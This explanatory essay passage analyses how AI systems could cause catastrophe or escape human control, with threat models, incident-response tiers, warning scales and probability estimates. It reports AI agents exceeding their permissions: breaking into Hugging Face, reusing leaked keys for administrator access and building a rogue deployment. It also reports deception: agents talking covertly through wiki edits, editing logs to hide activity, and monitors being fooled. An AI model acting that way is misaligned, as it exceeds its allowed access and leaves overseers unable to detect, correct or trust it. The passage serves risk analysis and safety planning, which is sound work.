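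An accidental incident should end once someone breaks the connection that drives it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic measures that people set up in advance and can easily reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. An adversary adapts to whatever people do, so an adversarial incident calls for deliberate, authorised steps that become more drastic as needed. Both kinds of response have three levels:

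| Severity class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the threat |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
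| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

OpenAI's automatic stop when a model reaches the internet is a circuit-breaker in this sense. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could introduce others now without much political difficulty, whereas the drastic measures need the kind of authorisation that states reserve for national security.

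In either case, people have to remove the threat before they relax the containment, or the incident will start again. Something like this happened to OpenAI in July, when agents were in contact again within about a day of the restart. Using a fresh copy of the compromised system had not removed whatever made them seek each other out.

The main difficulty with the proposal is knowing which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, yet the choice of response depends on them. The attack on Hugging Face looked adversarial, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and investigators needed the agents' transcripts to establish that. During an incident, people would know much less. A sensible plan would therefore start every response with the circuit-breaker, which is reversible and causes little disruption, and keep it tripped until someone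 had found the cause.

The more drastic measures could kill people. A long power cut would disrupt food supplies and stop life-support equipment, so officials would hesitate to order one on uncertain evidence. Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful by preparing reserves of food and medicine and backup sources of power in advance. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to be survivable. Similarly, the water utility's managers can readily switch off the maintenance agent if they still employ a planner who knows the pumps.

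## Routes from a compromised system to a catastrophe

The attack on Hugging Face forced the company's security team into an emergency response. But it did no major damage to the company's systems or customers, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. For agents to kill a million people, a break-in like this would have to lead to vastly greater harm, which premise 5 assumes is possible.

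Researchers have described several ways a compromised system could lead to a catastrophe. These descriptions are threat models, which set out who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. A threat model does not predict that the harm will happen, but it lets readers examine each step separately and rule out a route if any step is impossible.

### Four different outcomes

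Disruption, mass death, disempowerment and extinction require different things, although discussions of AI catastrophe often treat them as points on one scale. A disruption temporarily stops something people rely on. An agent needs only access to cause one, and people recover when they restore the service. Mass death requires physical effects on a great many people, but the effects need not be lasting or intended, and the survivors may still be in charge.

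Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide what happens to them. It requires lasting control, because people will try to take control back, but it could in principle happen without any deaths. Extinction requires killing everyone, including people in remote places, and continuing to kill after society has collapsed.

Evidence for one outcome may be weak evidence for another. A power cut lasting months could kill a great many people without bringing down any government. An AI system that ran the economy and that nobody could remove would disempower people even if they were healthy and well fed. Gruetzemacher adds that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to catastrophe, though he expects the resulting future to be worse than it could have been.

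### Influence inside an AI company

In August 2026, after investigating the Hugging Face attack, Cotra described a route to takeover. It begins when some of the agents that an AI company runs itself establish what METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. These agents weaken the company's security and monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI, including AI development, until the group effectively controls the company and its future models. If governments and armed forces depend on those models by then, the group could seize power over them too.

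People unknowingly provide much of what this route requires by supplying the computers, training the new models and delegating the tasks. Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to establish a lasting, hidden deployment within six months. That forecast covers only the beginning of the route, not the takeover.

METR's evidence suggests that agents would find it harder to sustain a rogue deployment than to start one. Early in 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker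 at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which this route requires.

METR also tested the monitoring by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The models METR studied had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR judged that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. This judgment is less reassuring given Lindsey's later warning that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

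A company also has to know that there is something to investigate. 80,000 Hours reports that, in a separate OpenAI test, agents that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack found keys the attackers had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. This set off an alarm on 19 July, which led OpenAI to discover the attack about a week after it had taken place.

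The main objection concerns motive. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July agents were trying to pass a test. Cotra replies that they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. That may be true, but it concerns the agents' ability rather than their motive. Her route also requires later models to adopt the group's aims, although each new model goes through its own training. Models trained in similar ways might share a tendency to help one another, but no one has shown that one generation of agents can pass a lasting aim to the next.

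### Agents that sustain themselves

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that agents have broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. It describes two other scenarios as still hypothetical: an agent infiltrating an AI company from within, as in Cotra's account, and a full escape, in which an agent keeps itself running outside anyone's control.

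METR published a threat model of this kind in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, the prospect worries researchers because shutting down a developer's own servers would no longer stop an agent that could reliably copy itself onto other computers and adapt to obstacles. The survey warns that the result could be AI systems optimised for survival and spread, with no regard for human values, and that people might never regain control.

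The agent would need to find computing power, keep it, and replace whatever it lost. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, a model did copy to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Bengio and colleagues judged that such demonstrations fell far short of robust survival.

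Uncertainty about AI agents' ability to replicate themselves is unusually high. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold in the real world. They rated most of the properties "weakly plausible" but replication only "speculative", because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the strength of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

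None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think that responsible studies of the most dangerous properties may never score highly on this. Nobody should release a self-copying agent onto the internet to find out whether it survives, so the evidence could stay weak even if agents became good at copying themselves.

Their review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and some older reasons for reassurance have since weakened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and estimated that replication would require doing tasks that take weeks. METR now reports that agents complete some projects of that length. But agents can easily check their progress on those projects, whereas an escaped agent would have to guess what its opponents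 knew and what they would do next.

Even if an agent might survive, a sceptic can ask how its survival would kill anyone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, point out that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. This is a good precedent for survival, but decades of worms have caused nothing close to a million deaths, so it is a poor precedent for catastrophe. An advanced model is also harder to hide than a worm, which is a small program, because the model needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity.

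Gruetzemacher lists five things that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People now run nearly all of them. An escaped agent could survive locally with only some of them, but to cause a catastrophe it would have to do something more, such as attack infrastructure.

### Infrastructure and armed forces

Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors warn that future AI systems with undesirable goals could gain control of the computer systems behind communications, banking, supply chains, armed forces and governments. In open conflict, such systems could use weapons, including biological ones. The paper, a short consensus statement, describes what sufficiently skilled systems might do but gives no probabilities.

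States could also give AI this power themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a military or corporate race could rush people into letting AI systems make decisions. It treats such races as a separate danger from rogue AI because the cause is competition between people, not the system's goals.

For an agent that has to break in, the hardest step is turning access to a computer network into lasting physical damage in many places at once. Interlocks, separate networks and differences between plants all make this difficult. 80,000 Hours says nobody knows what would have happened if a similar group of agents had attacked a bank, a hospital or a government agency. Agents have since attacked an Australian government healthcare site, among other targets, without doing significant damage. This is only slightly reassuring, because there is no sign that they were trying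 to do any.

How long a disruption lasts matters as much as how far it spreads. A hospital with a generator can cope with a day without mains electricity, but not a month if no fuel arrives. Sceptics can therefore cite repair crews and reserves, as well as barriers, as protection against catastrophe. To cause deaths on that scale, an attack would have to outlast both the reserves and the repair efforts, while people who had noticed it tried to stop it.

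People attacked by AI agents might not know who was responsible. Investigators often identify a country's hackers by their habits. In Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology says these clues disappear if everybody uses agents with the same tactics. A government would then find it harder to choose a response.

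Safeguards can also slow defenders down. Defense One reports that Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out how the agents had got in, but OpenAI's protections against misuse blocked them, so the engineers turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download. Downloadable models are generally only a few months behind the best ones, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI expects criminals to have one as capable as the model behind the Hugging Face attack. An attack on infrastructure may therefore come from people before it comes from a misaligned agent.

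### A cascade that nobody intended

Disaster could also come from many agents all doing permitted work, as when they compete for electricity in Gruetzemacher's example, or for cash in financial markets. This could happen even if premises 1 and 2 were both false.

Whether a failure spreads depends on how closely the systems are connected. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. One failure leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is:

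1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each failure in a network directly causes an average of r others, then when r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average total of two, including itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. If r is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and a single fault can bring down much of the network. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a network can seem safe for years and then become dangerous after its parts come to depend on one another slightly more.

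People trying to prevent a cascade can reduce r by disconnecting some systems or adding delays. They may also get a warning, because small cascades tend to grow as r approaches 1. But someone has to record the small cascades, and a company that sees only its own agents may not notice that failures are spreading further than they used to.

The weak point of this threat model is the scale of harm it assumes. A cascade among trading programs could destroy a great deal of money without killing anyone. To kill a million people, a cascade would have to disable something they need to stay alive and keep it disabled, even though disconnecting the programs would normally stop the cascade. A long disruption is most plausible if the first failures damage equipment that takes months to replace, or if people can no longer run the service themselves.

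Agents can interact in ways their developers did not plan, as OpenAI's test agents did in July. But those agents cooperated deliberately, so the case is better evidence that agents will find one another than that a harmless group will accidentally cause a disaster.

### A gradual handover of decisions

People could also lose control of AI systems without any failure or attack. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe that these systems will not have to scheme for influence that people have "freely handed over". Competition may push companies, governments and armed forces to reduce expensive human checks of AI decisions.

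Gruetzemacher, citing Kulveit and colleagues (2025), uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for people depending on AI for so long that they lose skills they need to survive, control over infrastructure, or the ability to agree to switch the systems off. At the water utility described earlier, this could begin with a planner who approves every schedule the agent suggests. When the planner retires, the utility doesn't hire another. Each of these decisions saves money and doesn't look dangerous, but ten years later nobody there can draw up a schedule, and switching off the agent would endanger the water supply.

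The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, and that both utopian and dystopian visions wrongly treat it like a separate species, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). Most people could not live long without electricity, but they still decide what to use it for, so dependence alone doesn't amount to disempowerment.

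The comparison with electricity is weaker for systems that make decisions, because electricity does not choose which patients to treat first or which companies get loans. People who delegate those choices still keep control while they can understand the results, overrule them and run the service another way. Delegation becomes dangerous when they lose all of those abilities, and proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument have to explain why people would let that happen in so many institutions at once. Competition is a reasonable explanation, but laws can require every competitor to keep human staff.

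Disempowerment would remove the protection against a catastrophe, but mass death would require a further step. A society that had handed its decisions to AI systems might prosper for a long time. People would die in large numbers only if the systems' goals came to conflict with keeping them alive, or if the systems failed when nobody could take over.

Researchers have also tested gradual delegation less than the other routes. Uuk and colleagues left it out of their review, and Bengio and colleagues, in discussing loss of control, concentrate on systems that actively undermine oversight. Experimental evidence is lacking partly because a gradual handover would take years and involve whole institutions, which makes it hard to test.

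### Speed, dependence and warning

The five routes differ most in how much they depend on people and how much time they would leave for a response. The entries below are rough judgements because the threat models include little about timing.

| Route | Speed | Physical power needed | Human help needed | Chance of early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence inside an AI company | Months or years | Little until the end | A great deal, mostly unwitting | Good if the company investigates, poor if it doesn't |
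| Self-sustaining agents | Copying could be quick, but growth would be slow | Computers and electricity | Some, because people run the data centres | Fair, because large models use a lot of computing power |
| Infrastructure and armed forces | Hours to weeks after an agent has access | A great deal | Little after a break-in, a lot if a state hands over authority | Poor for an attack, better for a handover |
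| Unintended cascade | Seconds to days | Control of something that people need to survive | None beyond connecting the agents | Fair if someone records small cascades |
| Gradual handover | Years or decades | None beyond what people hand over | Complete | Plentiful, but easy to ignore |

Attacks and cascades could happen faster than any committee could respond, so the protections against them have to be in place beforehand. A gradual handover leaves plenty of time to respond, but may never produce the kind of incident that makes people act. Influence inside a company would develop at a speed between these two, slowly enough for an investigation to succeed if the company had a reason to begin one.

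In 2026, warning signs appeared well before anyone acted on them. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, which they used as a message board. Independent researchers published the evidence only in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face attack. Once the company understood what had happened in July, it quarantined the model and put its largest planned training run on hold. That response suggests a warning can be very useful if someone recognises it.

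Several possible routes make a catastrophe more likely than any one of them would alone, because only one has to succeed. But a route that requires several steps is less likely than any single step, and people can stop it at several points. Cotra's account, for example, requires agents to gain influence inside a company, people to hand over decisions, and governments to become dependent. The routes also overlap, so one precaution can hinder more than one of them. If a company kept its own staff in charge of training new models, both hidden influence and gradual handover would be harder.

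### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

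They examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but they did not think it could kill everyone. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all, the nuclear winter would probably be less severe than the winter after the meteor impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

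The team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle for an AI would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale while evading international monitoring.

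Human extinction would be difficult to cause largely because even a tiny fraction of the population is many people. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even if 99.9999% died, about 8,000 people would survive. By contrast, a catastrophe that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000.

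According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions until it was too late
- the ability to keep operating without people after society began to collapse

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the study also concluded that AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

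RAND's results therefore offer little reassurance about premise 5, which requires only a catastrophe. A nuclear war that left survivors on every continent could still kill hundreds of millions of people, far more than the threshold of one million. An AI would not need to hunt down isolated communities, keep operating afterwards, or want anyone dead to cause such a disaster.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the RAND study also underestimates the risk of extinction. It claims that an AI that had already taken control could easily kill everyone. Past genocides show that those in power can destroy a population even with simple technology. An AI that people could not remove would not need to hurry or hide, and it could build whatever it needed to manage without people before it harmed them.

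This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single AI attack on people who can still resist. Several of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink or disappear if disempowerment came first. But the objection assumes the most disputed part of the argument, that an AI could gain such control and keep it. It also doesn't explain why the AI would want to kill everyone. An AI in control might cause human extinction without wanting to, much as people have wiped out other species by taking over their habitats, but it would still have to care very little about human survival.

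Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies halting AI development, because people also care about the benefits. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The last three would help even if AI never became dangerous, because people could cause the same disasters without it.

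## How severe and how likely: scales, estimates and disagreements

Premise 5 is that the harm could be catastrophic, but "could" covers anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. Published estimates of the probability vary almost as widely. Some of the variation comes from disagreement about AI, and the rest from people using the same words for different events.

### What counts as losing control

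Bengio and colleagues focus on cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher adopts their definition because it covers only catastrophic and existential risks, which need a different kind of emergency planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases where people give up control passively.

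Other definitions are much broader. Uuk and colleagues say that developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 US Senate bill under which loss of control occurs whenever a system breaks its operators' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended.

The table applies these definitions to the attack on Hugging Face and to a gradual handover of decisions that people can no longer reverse. The entries are judgements, since nobody wrote the definitions with these cases in mind.

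| Definition | Attack on Hugging Face | Irreversible gradual handover |
|---|---|---|
| The system breaks rules or exceeds its intended scope | Yes | No, if it does only what people asked |
| Developers cannot reliably predict or steer it | Probably | Outside the scope of the study |
| There is no clear path to regaining control | No | Yes |
| Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | Yes, though Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss systems that undermine control |

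People lost control of AI systems several times in 2026 under the Senate bill's definition, but this has never happened under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use. People who disagree about whether a loss of control has occurred may therefore agree about every fact.

### A scale for outcomes

Stix and colleagues respond to this confusion by dividing loss of control into three degrees. They plotted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic impact as a stand-in for both and warn that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact.

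A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic damage falls below the level at which US agencies treat an event as nationally significant. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and Stix and colleagues give human extinction as the example.

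On this scale the attack on Hugging Face looks like a deviation. A disaster that killed a million people before anyone stopped it would be bounded, so premise 5 requires only the middle degree. But that degree ranges from an event that just qualifies as a national emergency to one that kills most of humanity and leaves the survivors able to recover.

Some outcomes have no obvious place on the scale. An agent that copied itself across the internet, did little damage and was impossible to remove would be highly persistent but not severe. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain, although permanent disempowerment is the outcome that worries Carlsmith. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of any of the degrees.

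### A scale for warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a different kind of scale in February 2026. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats, and it tracks seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The level depends on how often these signs appear, in what combinations, and whether they appear in research, testing or real use.

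| Level | Name | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | High | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more signs together |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
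| 5 | Emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

There are six levels, although the institute describes them as five warning levels. The count is five only if it excludes Level 0, which carries no warning.

In February the Institute for Security and Technology took no position on the current level. On 6 August, its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, because the behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems and all the cases involved the same sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. In every case the testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

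Level 2 is debatable, even by the institute's own criteria. The institute found three signs in the most serious of the UK institute's test runs: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Three signs in one case is a criterion for Level 4, and so is strategic concealment, which that agent also attempted when it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The February table does not make clear whether an incident must meet one criterion or several. This incident belongs at Level 4 if one is enough, but not if incidents must also be widespread. A sceptic could argue for Level 1 instead, because all the agents were taking part in tests.

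The dispute matters because the institute intends the levels to trigger proportionate safeguards, and a company would do far more to prepare for Level 4 than for Level 2. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 would mean that the warning signs had become more consistent, but nobody has worked out how much more likely a catastrophe would then be.

### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent source of probability estimates is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can change their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

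For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new protections specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined different policies.

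The experts rated only risks on which they claimed expertise. Of the 272 experts, 125 rated misalignment, described in the survey as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". On average, they estimated a 9% chance that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 with pragmatic mitigations. This was 8 percentage points lower than their estimate under business as usual, which implies a business-as-usual estimate of about 17%.

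| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures can't be added up, because the categories overlap and one disaster could fall under several of them.

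The figures also depend on what the survey counted as a catastrophe. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did a financial loss of $100 billion or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so a misaligned system that did as much financial damage without killing anyone would count as catastrophic. The experts' 9% estimate covers all these kinds of catastrophe, so their estimate of the chance that misaligned AI will kill a million people must be lower, unless every catastrophe they had in mind was that deadly.

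Another reason for caution is that all 24 risks were given at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. That seems implausibly high for some risks on the list, such as exposure to toxic content and AI that performs worse for some groups than for others. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in the last box just because the form includes it, so part of the 9% may reflect the form's design.

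An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts in ten said 1% and the tenth said 81%, the mean would be 9%, though nobody gave a figure near that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about most.

### What the experts meant by a goal

Comments in the survey's supplement show that some of this disagreement was about the question itself. One expert blamed any harm on "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another thought AI tools could not yet create their own goals, though tools that can might exist in private testing.

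A third expert objected that this takes the idea of agency too literally. The expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a live database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself. In the expert's view, pursuing a subtask that conflicted with what people wanted was enough to count as having a goal. The mistake might cost a small company a few thousand dollars, but the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem. A few months later, PocketOS lost its database in much the same way.

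Someone who thinks AI has no goals should give a very low probability to "AI pursuing its own goals", even if they expect great harm from badly designed agents. The third expert would count that harm under misalignment. The panel's mean therefore combines answers to at least two questions.

Experts who agreed that AI could have goals still expected different kinds of harm. One expected many narrow agents, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller failures. Another predicted that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system sustain an attack on critical infrastructure. METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that AI is improving faster than this expert predicted, at least on tasks where progress is easy to check.

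### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the chances of future events and try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues report that participants in the tournaments most comparable to their survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The survey's estimate of 9% is at least 25 times as high.

They attribute the gap partly to the threshold. A catastrophe in those tournaments meant about 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity, instead of one million. Any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the probability of meeting the higher one cannot be greater.

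How much lower depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to the square root of that toll, raising the threshold 800-fold divides the chance by about 28, and 9% becomes 0.32%. If the chance is inversely proportional to the toll itself, 9% becomes 0.011%. These two illustrative rules give almost exactly the range that the tournaments produced. The different thresholds could therefore produce the whole gap even without any difference in the two groups' beliefs about AI.

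The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues and the tournament forecasters probably did not hold the same beliefs. The tournaments included "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less well calibrated. They add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each person rated only the subjects they already worked on.

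On the other hand, a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices may not carry over to an unprecedented technology. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because there have been none. The survey and the tournaments also predate the incidents of summer 2026, so their results don't reflect any effect those incidents may have had on people's views.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

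In April 2021, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, rather than estimating the chance of a catastrophe directly. His argument concerns systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking. All his estimates cover the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
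|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
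| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Joseph Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. His report estimated a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause one by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

The fourth row matters more than the last for premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Katrina, is closer to the kind of catastrophe at issue here than the permanent disempowerment of humanity is. Carlsmith's estimates imply a chance of about 14% for that much damage, nearly three times his headline figure.

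The estimate is a product, so doubling any one factor doubles the result. Raising the third probability from 40% to 80%, for example, gives about 10%. Raising the sixth to 100% changes almost nothing because it is already so high. The two factors at 40% are therefore the most worth arguing about. They are how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power, and whether people would recover after serious damage.

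The first two probabilities look too low today, because AI systems now outperform people at some scientific and hacking tasks and companies are competing to build agents. METR still found the agents weak at strategy in early 2026, so they may not fully meet Carlsmith's description. If both probabilities were raised to 100% and the rest left unchanged, the overall estimate would be 9.9%, so progress in AI could nearly double it even if nobody became more pessimistic about alignment.

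Carlsmith did not want readers to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that the story was "a very specific way things could go", and that most people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI.

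### Objections to multiplying

Yudkowsky calls one danger of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give any premise a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps makes it seem less likely. Ten premises at 90% each give the conclusion a probability of about 35%, even if someone considering it directly would have thought it very likely.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. The chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 41%. Multiplying their average chances of failing, which are 50% each, gives only 25%. This is too low because the failure of one safeguard is evidence that the world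 is careless, which raises the second's chance of failing to 82%. Carlsmith's figures are meant to allow for this. If power-seeking AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored many warnings. His 40% for the fifth premise should reflect that, but it is difficult to know whether it does so enough.

The third problem is that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two to it.

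Carlsmith fairly replies to the general objection that a one-step argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events really do require many conditions. As a check, he compressed his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this proves little, because he was already used to thinking about the original six.

### Whether people would get more than one chance

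Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In their view, developers grow AI systems rather than design them in detail, so training produces goals that only loosely resemble the intended ones. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route to it, just as a beginner playing a chess program can foresee losing but not the program's moves.

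In Carlsmith's terms, this argument raises the third, fourth and fifth probabilities toward 100%. If all three were 100% and his other figures stayed the same, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 49%. The argument's main factual claims are that training cannot reliably give a very capable system the goals its developers want, and that people could not correct such a system after it went wrong. The experiments on existing models do not settle the first claim, since safety training has carried over to new situations only some of the time.

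Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what an AI system can do from how much power it has to change the world. They argue that organisations would let a system make important decisions only after it had proved reliable at less important ones, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail those early trials. They expect AI to take decades to spread through risky industries, which would leave time to find and fix problems.

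In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they later agreed with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of runaway AI development, that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Both sides also agreed that AI that can do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. They differ largely over how soon such systems will arrive and how quickly organisations will give them power.

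The incidents of 2026 count partly against Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because the agents that entered Hugging Face did so without anyone giving them access. But breaking into a software company does not show that agents could take control of a power station, and the slow adoption of AI in physical industries fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well.

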